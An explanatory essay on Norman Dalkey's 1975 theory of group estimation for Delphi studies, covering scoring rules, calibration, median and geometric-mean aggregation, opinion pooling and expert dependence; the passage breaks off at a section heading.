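# Norman Dalkey's 1975 theory of group estimation

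## The question Dalkey asked and how he set it up

The Delphi method is a procedure for getting a single judgment from a group of experts. The members answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. After a few rounds, an organizer takes the median, or some other average, of the last answers as the group's estimate. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, that carried out studies for the US Air Force. RAND had worked on expert opinion since its early days, and the two men added the rounds of feedback in 1953. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an early trial of the method in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

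Delphi grew out of dissatisfaction with committees. The person who talks most in a meeting tends to sway the group, even if others know more, and Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, proposed anonymity as the remedy. Controlled feedback reduces what he called noise, the irrelevant or repetitive talk in a discussion. Taking a median weakens the pressure to compromise, because the group doesn't have to agree. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, a RAND memorandum on experiments with university students, reported that anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate.

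By then the method was spreading fast. In *The Delphi Method*, a book with the same title as the memorandum, Linstone and Turoff (1975) counted hundreds of Delphi studies by 1969 and thought the total might have passed a thousand by 1974. The theory behind the method developed more slowly. The book's part on evaluation opens with Dalkey's chapter "Toward a Theory of Group Estimation", in which he asked when, and why, a group's combined estimate deserves more trust than a single expert's. Dalkey had moved to the University of California at Los Angeles, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Department of Defense funded the work.

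Dalkey considered only the estimation of uncertain physical quantities, such as a date, a cost, the probability of an event or the performance of an untested piece of equipment. "Delphi" had come to cover many kinds of group exercise, and he left out most of them, along with the use of groups to settle goals and values.

### The group, the events and the rule

Dalkey considers a group *I* of individuals and a set *E* of possible events, such as "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow", or each year in which a new technology might first work. Member *i* gives an estimate *R*ᵢⱼ for event *E*ⱼ, and *R* stands for all these responses together. A flat prediction such as "it will rain tomorrow" counts as an estimate of 1 for rain and 0 for no rain.

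Outside the group there is an external process *P*, which determines what happens. *P* may single out one event or give each event a probability, and in general nobody knows it. Dalkey separates *P* from the prior probability *U*(*E*ⱼ), which is the probability of an event before any expert's answer is known. A meteorologist's climate records would supply one for rain. The group estimate then comes from a process *G*:

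*G* = *G*[*I*, *E*, *R*]

The square brackets indicate that *G* need not be a simple formula applied to *R*. In a real Delphi study, *G* can include discussion, several rounds of revision and rules about which answers go back to the members. The mathematics applies only when *G* reduces to a formula, such as "take the median of the responses", and Dalkey's theoretical arguments deal with that case.

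### Keeping score

People who ran Delphi studies had mostly avoided scoring them. Often there was no data to check a forecast against, or the forecast could not be checked for a decade. But a theory of better and worse estimates needs a score, so Dalkey used one for quantities and another for probabilities.

For a quantity that is always positive, he measured the log error. With *R* as the estimate and *T* as the true answer,

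log error = |ln(*R* / *T*)|

Suppose a machine costs $1,000. Estimates of $2,000 and $500 both have a log error of ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas plain subtraction would make the first error twice as large as the second. Since log error depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value, one can also average it over questions about costs, weights and populations without the largest numbers dominating the average.

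The measure does not work for quantities that can be negative, and Dalkey knew of no comparable measure that did. He lists dates among the suitable quantities, but they are more awkward than he suggests, because someone must first choose a starting point for counting years, and the error depends on that choice. If an expert predicts in 1975 that something will arrive in 1985 and it arrives in 1995, the log error is 0.69 when years are counted from the forecast (10 against 20) but 0.005 when calendar years are used (1985 against 1995).

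For probabilities he chose the logarithmic score,

*S* = *A* log *R* + *B*

where *R* is the probability the forecaster gave to the event that happened, and *A* and *B* only set the scale. With *A* = 1, *B* = 0 and natural logarithms, a forecaster who gives rain 80 percent scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry. Higher is better, and zero is perfect.

This score is attractive because forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, reporting 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. Reporting 90 percent lowers it to −0.76, and reporting 50 percent lowers it to −0.69. For any belief *q* and report *R*, the expected score *q* ln *R* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *R*) peaks where *q*/*R* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *R*), which is true only when *R* = *q*. A simpler score, equal to the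 probability placed on the actual outcome, would reward exaggeration. The same forecaster would expect 0.58 from reporting 70 percent and 0.70 from reporting 100 percent.

Dalkey states the general condition for a set of events. The expected score must be highest when the reported probabilities equal the believed ones:

Σ *q*ⱼ *S*ⱼ(*q*) ≥ Σ *q*ⱼ *S*ⱼ(*R*)

A family of scores meets this requirement. Dalkey chose the logarithmic score partly because it depends only on the probability given to the event that occurred. Its practical drawback is severe but rare. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, so users cut the scale off at some very small probability.

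The inequality also holds if *q* stands for the true probabilities instead of the forecaster's beliefs. In that case it shows that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities, so the same score rewards both honesty and accuracy.

Designing a Delphi study can now be treated as an optimization problem, where the goal is to find the process *G* that gives the group the highest expected score. Dalkey points out that this problem has no definite answer as stated, because the expected score may depend on the unknown *P*. One solution is to look for a rule that has some advantage whatever *P* is. Another, which starts with the single expert, is to replace knowledge of *P* with knowledge about the experts, especially how well they have estimated before.

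### One head or none

Dalkey identified two assumptions behind Delphi studies. The first is that an expert's judgment can substitute for direct knowledge where data or theory is lacking, which he called the "one head is better than none" rule. The second is that, in a wide variety of situations, a group's judgment is preferable to that of a typical member, or "*n* heads are better than one". This is a much weaker claim than saying that the group does better than its best member.

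The second rule is partly a truism, since a group has at least as much relevant information as any of its members. It also has at least as much misinformation, as Dalkey had noted in 1969, and a bad procedure may pool that instead. He had listed several such truisms in 1967 and conceded that they did not amount to a theory.

The first rule needs support too. An expert who simply knows the answer poses no difficulty. Once knowledge is incomplete, equally qualified experts give different answers, and somebody has to decide how far to trust each. Dalkey thought it hardly in doubt that informed people can make useful estimates from partial information. What he lacked was a way to judge how good a specific estimate was likely to be, using evidence available beforehand. The literature on decision analysis offered him about six desirable features:

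- honesty, when the report matches what the expert believes
- accuracy, when the estimate scores well against the truth
- definiteness, when probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, or a range for a quantity is narrow
- realism, when events that the expert calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time
- certainty, when the expert has firm grounds for the probability itself
- freedom from bias, when no recognizable class of questions departs from the expert's general record (the chapter later uses "bias" for something else, a ratio of error to spread).

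Dalkey uses two coins to distinguish certainty from definiteness. Someone who has tossed an ordinary coin many times gives heads a probability of one half and is confident of it. The same person may also say one half for an oddly shaped coin that nobody has tossed, but with very little confidence. A single probability doesn't show this difference. The logarithmic score doesn't either, because its average is the same for both coins if their true chances of heads average one half. The only visible sign of certainty was experts' ratings of their own competence. Dalkey had reported in 1967 that these ratings did not correlate significantly with individual performance, though they did help to pick out slightly better subgroups.

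### Realism and the realism curve

Dalkey's account of the single expert depends mainly on realism, which most later writers call calibration. Realism is a property of a long series of estimates. A single forecast of 70 percent cannot be realistic or unrealistic, because the event either happens or does not.

To measure an expert's realism, one collects every occasion on which the expert gave a probability of 70 percent, counts how often the event occurred, and does the same for 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. Plotting the observed frequency against the stated probability gives the expert's realism curve. For a fully realistic expert, the curve is the diagonal, where each frequency equals the stated probability. The typical curve that Dalkey draws is flatter, because events that people call likely happen less often than they say, and events that they call unlikely happen more often. He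 suggests measuring the departure from the diagonal by averaging the squared gaps at each stated probability, with more weight on the probabilities the expert uses most.

A known curve would be very useful because it translates opinions into frequencies. If events that an expert rates at 90 percent have happened 75 percent of the time, a user can treat the expert's next rating of 90 percent as 75 percent. On such events, this correction improves the average logarithmic score from −0.65 to −0.56.

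Realism does not measure knowledge, though. In a town where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster might say 50 percent every morning. Another might say 90 percent on half the mornings and 10 percent on the rest, with rain on 90 percent of the days in the first group and 10 percent of the days in the second. Both forecasters are perfectly realistic, but only the second helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. Their average scores are −0.69 and −0.33, respectively.

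Dalkey therefore defines an expert's knowledgeability *K* as the average score of the expert's reports, weighted by how often the expert makes each one. He says that, for a given pattern of reports, *K* is highest when the expert is fully realistic. This is true only if one holds the observed frequencies fixed and adjusts the reports to fit them. A forecaster who always says 90 percent and is always right is unrealistic, but scores better than one who always says 90 percent and is right nine times in ten.

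Even a reliable ranking by *K* would not justify consulting only the top expert. The top expert may not have the best answer to a particular question, and a combination of several experts can sometimes achieve a higher *K* than any one of them alone.

### Questions on which a coin does better

All this assumes that an expert's record on past questions carries over to the next one. Dalkey's most troubling reason for doubting that comes from the design of intelligence and achievement tests. Test designers measure a question's difficulty by the probability that a random member of the target population answers it correctly. That probability is near 1 for very easy questions and falls towards 0 for very hard ones. So on true-or-false questions beyond a certain difficulty, people are right less than half the time and would do better to toss a coin.

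People with a little knowledge often do worse than they would by guessing. Asked whether Reno, Nevada, lies east or west of Los Angeles, many people reason that Nevada is east of California and answer "east", but Reno is further west. Theories of subjective probability suggest instead that a person who knows less and less falls towards 50 percent, the level of pure guessing, and no lower.

Delphi studies deal almost by definition with hard questions. If experts go wrong on these questions the way test-takers do, the "one head is better than none" rule fails for the questions that led someone to consult experts. Dalkey had no good data on whether experts make the same kind of errors, but he saw no good reason to think that real-life estimates were exempt.

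As Dalkey partly acknowledges, the coin beats the expert only if one can identify the treacherous questions in advance. Anyone who could do that would not need the coin, because reversing the answers of an expert who is right 30 percent of the time makes them right 70 percent of the time. A test designer can find such questions by trying them on a sample of people and checking the answers, but no one can yet check a forecast about the distant future. The danger is real but hard to act on, and an expert's overall realism curve may not show it, because easy questions can make up for the hard ones.

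Dalkey ended his examination of the single expert by acknowledging that substituting judgment for knowledge depends on three assumptions: experts are roughly realistic, their realism curves stay stable across a wide range of questions, and knowledgeability is a lasting trait of the person. "At the moment, these are hypotheses, not well-demonstrated generalizations," he wrote in Linstone and Turoff's book. Nobody had drawn detailed realism curves for the kinds of experts and subjects that Delphi studies used, and he did not know how much training, rewards or group pressure might change them.

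Part of the difficulty is that even a rough curve takes hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes, because if a fully realistic expert makes 20 forecasts at 70 percent, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily come true. Experts on rare or distant events seldom have that many forecasts to check.

Dalkey then took the first assumption as given and examined the second. He compared three ways of combining a group's estimates, which treat them as repeated readings from an imperfect instrument, as evidence to be weighed by probability theory, or as inputs to a rule derived from axioms.

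## Mathematical arguments: what a median or an average guarantees

The theory of errors treats a panel's answers like a surveyor's repeated readings of the same distance. The surveyor takes the average as the best estimate and uses the spread to judge how far off it might be. In Dalkey's version, each expert's answer is a reading with some random error, and the expert's skill and information are properties of the instrument.

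In his chapter in Linstone and Turoff, Dalkey wrote that this view seemed most popular in the Soviet Union, and that a rough, unstated version of it lay behind much of the statistics in applied Delphi studies. As far as he knew, nobody had turned it into a coherent theory, and people used it as a helpful analogy.

### Errors that multiply

The ordinary theory of errors assumes that a reading is the true value plus many small, independent errors. By the central limit theorem, the sum of these errors roughly follows a bell curve as long as none of them dominates.

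Dalkey assumed that errors in expert estimates multiply instead. One question in his RAND experiments asked how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Someone might answer it by multiplying three guesses: the population, the share of people living in cities, and the number of telephones per city dweller. If the first guess is 20 percent too high, the second is half what it should be and the third is 50 percent too high, the answer comes to 1.2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.9 times the true number. In general, with *k* such factors,

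*R* = *T* × *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*ₖ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln *R* = ln *T* + ln *F*₁ + ln *F*₂ + … + ln *F*ₖ

The central limit theorem now applies to ln *R*. If there are many independent factors and none dominates, the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve, meaning the estimates have a lognormal distribution. The estimates have a long tail on the high side, since an answer can be ten times too high but never more than 100 percent too low.

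The choice of average matters when the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve. Suppose the curve is centered at ln *T*, where *T* is the true value, and has a standard deviation of σ. The median and the geometric mean of the distribution then both equal *T*. The ordinary average is *T* × e^(σ²/2), because a few very high answers pull it up. With σ = 1, it is 65 percent too high.

If the experts' errors are also independent, the geometric mean of *n* answers has a typical log error of σ/√*n*. For 16 experts and σ = 1, that is 0.25, or a factor of about 1.3. An error that all the experts share moves the center of the curve away from the truth, and adding experts does not correct it.

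Dalkey acknowledged that no theory explained why the errors should multiply, and that the "errors" came from different people, not from one device used repeatedly. The central limit theorem applies to the factors within one person's calculation. For the whole panel's estimates to be lognormal, everyone's factors must also come from the same distributions. If half the panel works from population figures and the other half scales up from a number they remember for Egypt, the logarithms of the estimates could have two peaks.

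A lognormal pattern would not prove that errors had multiplied. The first answers in Dalkey's experiments were close to lognormal, but in his 1969 memorandum he took this as a sign that people were thinking in ratios, about the rough size of the answer.

Dalkey saw another advantage in this approach, which is that the averages it recommends provably do better than the group's average member, whatever process determines the truth. He knew of no other approach with this property. But the proofs do not depend on the theory of errors. They hold for any list of answers, even if the experts copied from each other or all made the same mistake. The median, the geometric mean and a pooled probability each have a guarantee of this kind, but the guarantees differ.

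### The median against half the group

In his memorandum, Dalkey calls it a "near-tautology" that taking the median of a panel's answers is at least as good as picking an expert at random when there is no way to tell who knows most. This is because the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the group. He does not repeat the argument in the 1975 chapter.

The median is at least as close to the truth as at least half the members' answers. Suppose the median *M* lies at or below the truth *T*. By definition, at least half the members answered *M* or less. None of those answers is closer to *T* than *M* is, because *M* lies between them and *T*. If *M* lies above *T*, the same argument applies to the members who answered *M* or more. The proof uses only the order of the answers, so it works for log error as well as for plain distance.

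This is a weak guarantee, as Dalkey acknowledged. In a group of five, the median is sure to match or beat three members, but one of those three is the person who gave the median answer.

Dalkey also remarked, more loosely, that if the truth lies within the range of the answers, the median is in general closer to it than *more* than half the group. Suppose five experts answer 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, with a median of 40. If the truth is 50, the median is off by 10 and every other answer is off by at least 30. If the truth is 110, still within the range, the median is off by 70, while the answers of 80 and 160 are off by 30 and 50, so the median is closer than only two of the five answers.

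Whether Dalkey's remark holds depends on where the truth falls in the range of answers. When the truth is above the median, the median is closer to it than every lower answer, and needs to be closer than only one higher answer. The highest answer is the easiest to beat, and the median beats it if the truth is less than halfway from the median to that answer. The same reasoning works on the low side. In the example, the remark is true when the truth lies between 25 and 100, and false in the rest of the range from 10 to 160.

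That favorable zone covers half the range for any group whose answers all differ. So the remark is a good rule if true values tend to fall near the middle of the answers, but a poor one if the experts share a large error, which would likely put the truth near one end of the range or outside it.

### The geometric mean against the average error

In the chapter, Dalkey makes a different claim: the error of the geometric mean is smaller than the members' average error. ("No larger" would be exact.) Let *e*ᵢ = ln(*R*ᵢ/*T*) be member *i*'s error on the logarithmic scale, with a plus sign if the answer is too high and a minus sign if it is too low. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the error of the geometric mean *G* is the average of the members' errors:

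ln(*G*/*T*) = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Therefore

|ln(*G*/*T*)| ≤ (|*e*₁| + |*e*₂| + … + |*e*ₙ|)/*n*

The left side is the log error of the geometric mean, and the right side is the members' average log error.

The two sides are equal if all the errors go in the same direction. If some members are too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel, and the geometric mean's error is strictly smaller than the members' average error. The geometric mean of the five answers above is also 40. If the truth is 50, the geometric mean's log error is 0.22 and the members' average log error is 0.88. If the truth is 200, which is higher than every answer, both errors are 1.61.

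Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, used the term "bracketing" for cases where two people's estimates fall on either side of the truth. If the truth is 50 and two judges say 40 and 60, each is off by 10 but their average is exactly right. If they say 40 and 45, their average is off by 7.5, the same as their average error. Larrick and Soll found that people often believe averaging never reduces the error below the judges' average error.

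The mistake appeared when participants reasoned from summary data, from specific instances and in purely conceptual terms. It was less common when bracketing was more frequent and when the experimenters made bracketing easier to see. Larrick and Soll suggested that people have few opportunities to learn the benefits of averaging. This may be part of why committees and managers look for the one right expert, although the experiments did not test that.

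The guarantee for the geometric mean does not extend to the median. Suppose three experts answer 1, 1 and 10, and the truth is 10. The median is 1, with a log error of 2.30, but the experts' average log error is 1.54. The geometric mean, 2.15, has a log error equal to that average. If the truth is 1 instead, the median is exactly right, but the geometric mean is further from the truth than two of the three experts, so it lacks the median's guarantee.

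Dalkey noted in the memorandum that the two criteria are not equivalent and that either could be right for a particular decision. In a contest where the closest guess wins, the number of people one beats is what matters. The average error is more relevant to a buyer whose losses grow with the size of the error.

The median's log error can never be more than twice the members' average log error. At least half the members are as far off as the median or further, so their errors alone make the average at least half the median's error.

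In the chapter, Dalkey argued that the median is a reasonable substitute for the geometric mean because the two are equal in a lognormal distribution, and that it was already the most widely used summary in applied studies. The argument assumes that the logarithms of the answers are spread symmetrically around their center, which is true of a lognormal distribution but not of answers such as 1, 1 and 10. It also treats a small panel as if it were the whole distribution, but the median and geometric mean of a dozen answers drawn from a lognormal distribution usually differ. In large samples from such a distribution, the median is typically about 25 percent further from the center than the geometric mean is.

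Delphi studies rely on the assumption when they take the median of the final round, but it is also weakest there. Dalkey had found in 1969 that answers no longer looked lognormal after one round of feedback.

There is still a good practical reason to use the median, because wild answers barely affect it. If a typing error turns 160 into 160,000 in the group of five, the median stays at 40, but the geometric mean rises from 40 to 159. This robustness does not give the median the guarantee that Dalkey stated for the geometric mean.

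### Pooling probabilities

Dalkey's main result in this part of the chapter concerns probabilities. Each of the *n* members gives a probability *R*ᵢⱼ to every possible event *E*ⱼ, and each member's probabilities add up to 1. For each event, the group takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities. These geometric means usually add up to less than 1, so the group multiplies them all by the same number *C* to bring the total back to 1:

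*G*ⱼ = *C* × (*R*₁ⱼ × *R*₂ⱼ × … × *R*ₙⱼ)^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives

log *G*ⱼ = (log *R*₁ⱼ + log *R*₂ⱼ + … + log *R*ₙⱼ)/*n* + log *C*

The left side is the group's logarithmic score if event *E*ⱼ happens. The first term on the right is the members' average score for the same event. So the group beats the average member by log *C*. Since *C* is the same for every event, the gain is the same whatever happens, and it is also the gain in expected score, whatever the true probabilities are. Dalkey writes this as

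*S*(*G*) = *S*(*R*) + log *C*

where *S*(*R*) is the members' average expected score.

It remains to show that log *C* is never negative. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers. The ordinary averages of the members' probabilities add up to 1, so the geometric means add up to 1 or less, and *C* must be at least 1. *C* equals 1 only when all the members give the same probabilities, and the group then repeats them and gains nothing.

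Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.5. The geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632 for rain and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316 for no rain. They add up to 0.949, so *C* = 1.054, and the group's probability of rain is 2/3.

| | Forecaster who says 0.8 | Forecaster who says 0.5 | Average of the two | Group (2/3) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | −0.223 | −0.693 | −0.458 | −0.405 | 0.053 |
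| It stays dry | −1.609 | −0.693 | −1.151 | −1.099 | 0.053 |

In both cases one of the forecasters does better than the group. This always happens on yes-or-no questions when the forecasters disagree, because the group's probability lies between the members' lowest and highest probabilities. The guarantee compares the group only with its average member.

With three or more possible events, the group can be more confident than anyone in it. Suppose three firms are bidding for a contract and two experts each give firm A a 50 percent chance. One expert gives B 49 percent and C 1 percent, and the other gives B 1 percent and C 49 percent. The group's probability for A is 78 percent, because each of the other firms has an expert who almost rules it out. If A wins, the group scores better than both experts, but if B wins, it scores far worse than the expert who gave B 49 percent.

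A large gain does not make the group accurate either. If one forecaster says 99 percent and the other says 1 percent, the group's forecast is 50 percent, which is no better than a coin toss. Its gain over the average member is still 1.61, thirty times larger than in the rain example, because one of the two forecasters is certain to score very badly. The guarantees for the median and the geometric mean have the same limitation. If every expert answers 1,000 and the truth is 10, both guarantees hold, but the group is wrong by a factor of 100.

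Zero probabilities cause a further problem. In *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, which rederives Dalkey's identity for combinations of neural networks, Heskes pointed out that if one expert gives an event zero probability, the group must do so too, whatever the others think. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of one and another gives it zero, the geometric means for rain and no rain are both zero, and the rule produces no group estimate, even though Dalkey's general setup allows such predictions.

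### A matching average for each score

Dalkey presented his result as one example of many that use other averages and other scores, and he credited a version for squared errors to his RAND colleague Thomas Brown. In that version, the group takes the ordinary average of the members' probabilities. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the error is the squared distance from that number. Then

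group's squared error = members' average squared error − average squared distance of the members from the group

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof. Each member's error is the group's error plus the member's difference from the group. When this sum is squared and averaged over the members, the cross terms cancel because the differences from an average add up to zero. In the rain example, the ordinary average is 0.65, and the group's squared error is 0.0225 below the members' average squared error whether or not it rains.

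Researchers in machine learning know this identity from a 1994 paper by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) warns that people often wrongly cite it as the reason every kind of combination works. The identity holds for squared error with the ordinary average, and it fails if only one of them is changed. For example, if the truth is 1 and the members answer 1, 1 and 10, their ordinary average of 4 has a log error of 1.39, while the members' average log error is 0.77.

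Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, generalized this pattern to proper scoring rules, which reward honesty as the logarithmic score does. Under a mild technical condition, each such rule has a matching way of pooling probabilities that beats the members' average score by the same amount whatever happens. The amount is positive unless everyone agrees. The logarithmic score matches Dalkey's rescaled geometric mean, and the quadratic score, which is based on squared error, matches the ordinary average. The result also holds when experts have unequal weights, as long as the group's score is compared with the weighted average of theirs.

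Neyman and Roughgarden also proved that no other forecast guarantees as large a gain. If another forecast did, it would have to score at least as well as the matching pool for every event, because the pool gains the same amount for every event. Someone who believed the pool's probabilities could then report the other forecast and expect to score at least as well, which is impossible under a proper scoring rule.

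This gives Dalkey's choice of the geometric mean a limited justification that he did not have. If the two rain forecasters use the ordinary average of 0.65, they gain 0.027 in logarithmic score if it rains and 0.101 if it stays dry. The rescaled geometric mean gains 0.053 either way, so its worst case is better. But if dry weather is likely, the ordinary average has the higher expected score. The ordinary average also never does worse than the average member on this score, as Heskes noted, but its gain depends on the outcome.

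In all these identities, the gain grows with the members' disagreement. But members who disagree more may also be less accurate, so Wood and colleagues argued that groups should balance the two effects rather than seek out disagreement. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found an example of this balance in forecasts from AI models. The hardest model to replace in their best combination was only the third most accurate on its own, but its forecasts were less similar to the others'.

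None of these identities compares the group with its best member. Neyman and Roughgarden came closer to that by using a record of past results. In their method, a group answering a long series of questions adjusts the experts' weights after each outcome. The group's total shortfall, compared with the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight, grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, so the shortfall per question shrinks towards zero. Because fixed weights can put everything on a single expert, the group does almost as well as its best member or better in the long run. The theorem requires a score with a lower limit, which the quadratic score has and Dalkey's logarithmic score lacks.

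## Mathematical arguments: treating experts as evidence, and the limits set by axioms

If five experts each give an event a probability of 2/3, every average of their answers is 2/3. But if they reached that figure separately, from different evidence, there seem to be stronger grounds for expecting the event than if only one had. Dalkey's probabilistic approach is meant to capture this extra strength by treating each answer as evidence, like a barometer reading, and estimating how probable the event is given all the answers together.

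### From realism curves to a formula

In principle, records could settle the question by providing a joint realism curve, the group equivalent of a single expert's realism curve. It would show how often events happen for each combination of estimates, such as 70 percent from one expert, 40 percent from another and 90 percent from a third. In his chapter in Linstone and Turoff, Dalkey thought that a few meteorologists might supply enough data by forecasting rain in one place many thousands of times. For most subjects, he thought a joint curve would be impossible to obtain. Even five experts who use only the eleven probabilities 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent can produce 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations.

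Dalkey therefore looked for a way to calculate the joint curve from individual curves, which need much less data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an event *E* once the group has made its reports *R*:

*P*(*E* | *R*) = *U* × *P*(*R* | *E*) / *P*(*R*)

Here *U* is the prior probability, *P*(*R* | *E*) is the chance that the group makes these reports when the event happens, and *P*(*R*) is the chance that it makes them whether or not the event happens. Dalkey split both *P*(*R* | *E*) and *P*(*R*) into a part for each expert and a correction for dependence among the experts.

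The correction *D*(all) is the probability of the whole set of reports divided by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose two forecasters each predict rain on half of all days. If they were independent, they would both predict it on 25 percent of days. If they do so on 40 percent, *D*(all) for that pair of reports is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. *D*(*E*) is the same ratio calculated only for occasions when the event happens. Putting these into Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

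*P*(*E* | *R*) = [*D*(*E*) / *D*(all)] × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ) / *U*ⁿ⁻¹

where *r*ᵢ is the probability of the event given expert *i*'s report alone. The expert's realism curve supplies it, and for a fully realistic expert it equals the report.

Treating the experts as independent and setting both corrections to 1 can give a probability greater than 1. Dalkey wrote down the resulting formula but warned that its simplicity was misleading. For five realistic experts who each say 2/3 and a prior of 1/2, it gives (2/3)⁵/(1/2)⁴ = 2.11.

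The formula fails because the two corrections cannot both be 1 if the experts know something. Forecasters who understand the weather tend to predict rain on wet days, so their forecasts are correlated over the year even if they share no information. Their forecasts can still be independent given the weather, meaning that on wet days one forecaster's mistakes don't help predict another's. In the example, this kind of independence makes *D*(all) equal to 2.17, and dividing 2.11 by 2.17 gives a sensible 0.97.

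The distinction matters because Dalkey argued that the Bayesian approach works only if at most one expert knows anything about the event. *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*, a 1981 note in *Management Science*, traced this objection to assuming both kinds of independence at once. The approach needs only independence given the event.

Dalkey's exact formula avoids *D*(all) altogether. He wrote the same expression for "not *E*" and used the fact that the two probabilities add up to 1. The result is easiest to read in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

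group odds = prior odds × *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ × *D*(*E*)/*D*(not *E*)

Each *k*ᵢ is expert *i*'s odds divided by the prior odds, so it measures how far that expert's report should move someone who knew only the prior.

### Five experts who agree

Suppose five fully realistic experts each give a probability of 2/3, their reports are independent given the event, and the prior probability is 1/2. The prior odds are 1 and each expert's odds are 2, so each report doubles the odds. The group's odds are 2⁵ = 32, and its probability is 32/33, or about 97 percent. Averaging the reports would give 2/3 for a group of any size.

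The answer depends heavily on the prior. The table keeps the five reports of 2/3 and changes nothing else.

| Prior probability | Group probability |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 86% |
| 2/3 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 11% |

If the prior probability was already 2/3, the five experts' reports of 2/3 add no new evidence, and the combined estimate stays at 2/3. If the prior was 0.8, each expert has found reasons to think the event *less* likely, and together those reasons lower the estimate to 11 percent, far below anyone's report.

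Dalkey knew that the prior was a weak point. Climate records can supply a prior for rain, and a simple extrapolation can supply one for a trend. In many other cases the background information is too miscellaneous to yield a probability, which is partly why people consult experts. The statistician R. A. Fisher had preferred to omit priors and work only with the evidence. Dalkey found that harder to defend here, because the formula uses the prior *n* − 1 times.

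Dependence can remove all the gain from consulting more than one expert. If all five experts got their figure from the same source, the first report doubles the odds and the other four add nothing. The dependence term is then 1/16, which reduces the odds from 32 to 2 and the probability to 2/3. If three experts used one source and two used another, the five count as two, and the probability is 80 percent.

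Experts' estimates can also hide private evidence against the information they share. Suppose two experts each say 2/3, but both have read a report that alone would justify 80 percent. Each must have found private evidence that halved the odds from 4 to 2. If their private findings are independent, the combined odds are 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, so the group's estimate should be 50 percent. *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) also found that this kind of dependence affects the combined estimate in surprising ways.

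Anonymity does not solve the problem. As Dalkey pointed out, people who never meet may have read the same book the day before. Delphi's later rounds probably make it worse, because by then every member has read the same summary of the group's answers.

### How many experts a group is worth

A group of *n* partly dependent experts is worth some number of independent experts between one and *n*. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied experts whose errors follow a joint normal distribution and found that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low".

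The simplest case shows why. If all the experts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, then *n* experts are worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7, and no number of experts is worth more than 2. If the evidence behind the five reports of 2/3 follows this model, the group's probability is 76 percent instead of 97. Adding more experts who also say 2/3 can never raise it above 80 percent.

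For a yes-or-no question with a prior of 1/2, the probabilistic formula for independent experts adds the logarithms of their odds, while Dalkey's rescaled geometric mean averages them. Averaging in effect gives the whole group the weight of one expert. Both rules therefore involve an assumption about how dependent the experts are, but that assumption is explicit only in the probabilistic approach.

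Later Bayesian models needed the same missing information. Peter Morris, whose doctoral dissertation Dalkey cites, proposed multiplying the experts' probability distributions by a joint calibration function that accounts for their skill and dependence. Abramson observed in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches* that this replaces the problem of combining opinions with that of specifying the function.

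### Why Dalkey called the approach risky

The rescaled geometric mean always scores at least as well as the average member. The probabilistic approach has no such guarantee, so Dalkey called it "risky". Its estimate can be much more accurate than any member's under favorable conditions, but much worse than every member's under unfavorable ones.

Suppose five experts each tell an organizer that the probability is 2/3, and the organizer assumes they are independent and announces 32/33. The table shows the average logarithmic score of that forecast and of repeating 2/3.

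| Why the experts agree | How often the event happens | Score for 32/33 | Score for 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have independent evidence | 97% | −0.14 | −0.43 |
| They share one source | 67% | −1.19 | −0.64 |
| They know nothing | 50% | −1.76 | −0.75 |

The bolder forecast gains 0.29 if the assumption is right and loses 0.55 if the experts share a source. It yields a net gain only if the event happens at least 86 percent of the time when all five experts say 2/3.

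Dalkey defined a forecast's net score as its score minus the score from announcing the prior. If the dependence terms are small, the expected net score of a group of *n* people is *n* times its average member's. The risk he described is that this multiplies losses as well as gains. If the members of a group of five do worse than the prior on average, the group's expected loss is five times the average member's.

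But the terms are not small when the experts are informative, because *D*(all) is then well above 1. In the 32/33 example, if the event happens, each member gains 0.29 over the prior and the group gains 0.66, or 2.3 times as much. If it does not, each member loses 0.41 and the group loses 2.80, or 6.9 times as much. The approach is therefore riskier than one would expect from Dalkey's multiple.

### Four postulates and an impossibility

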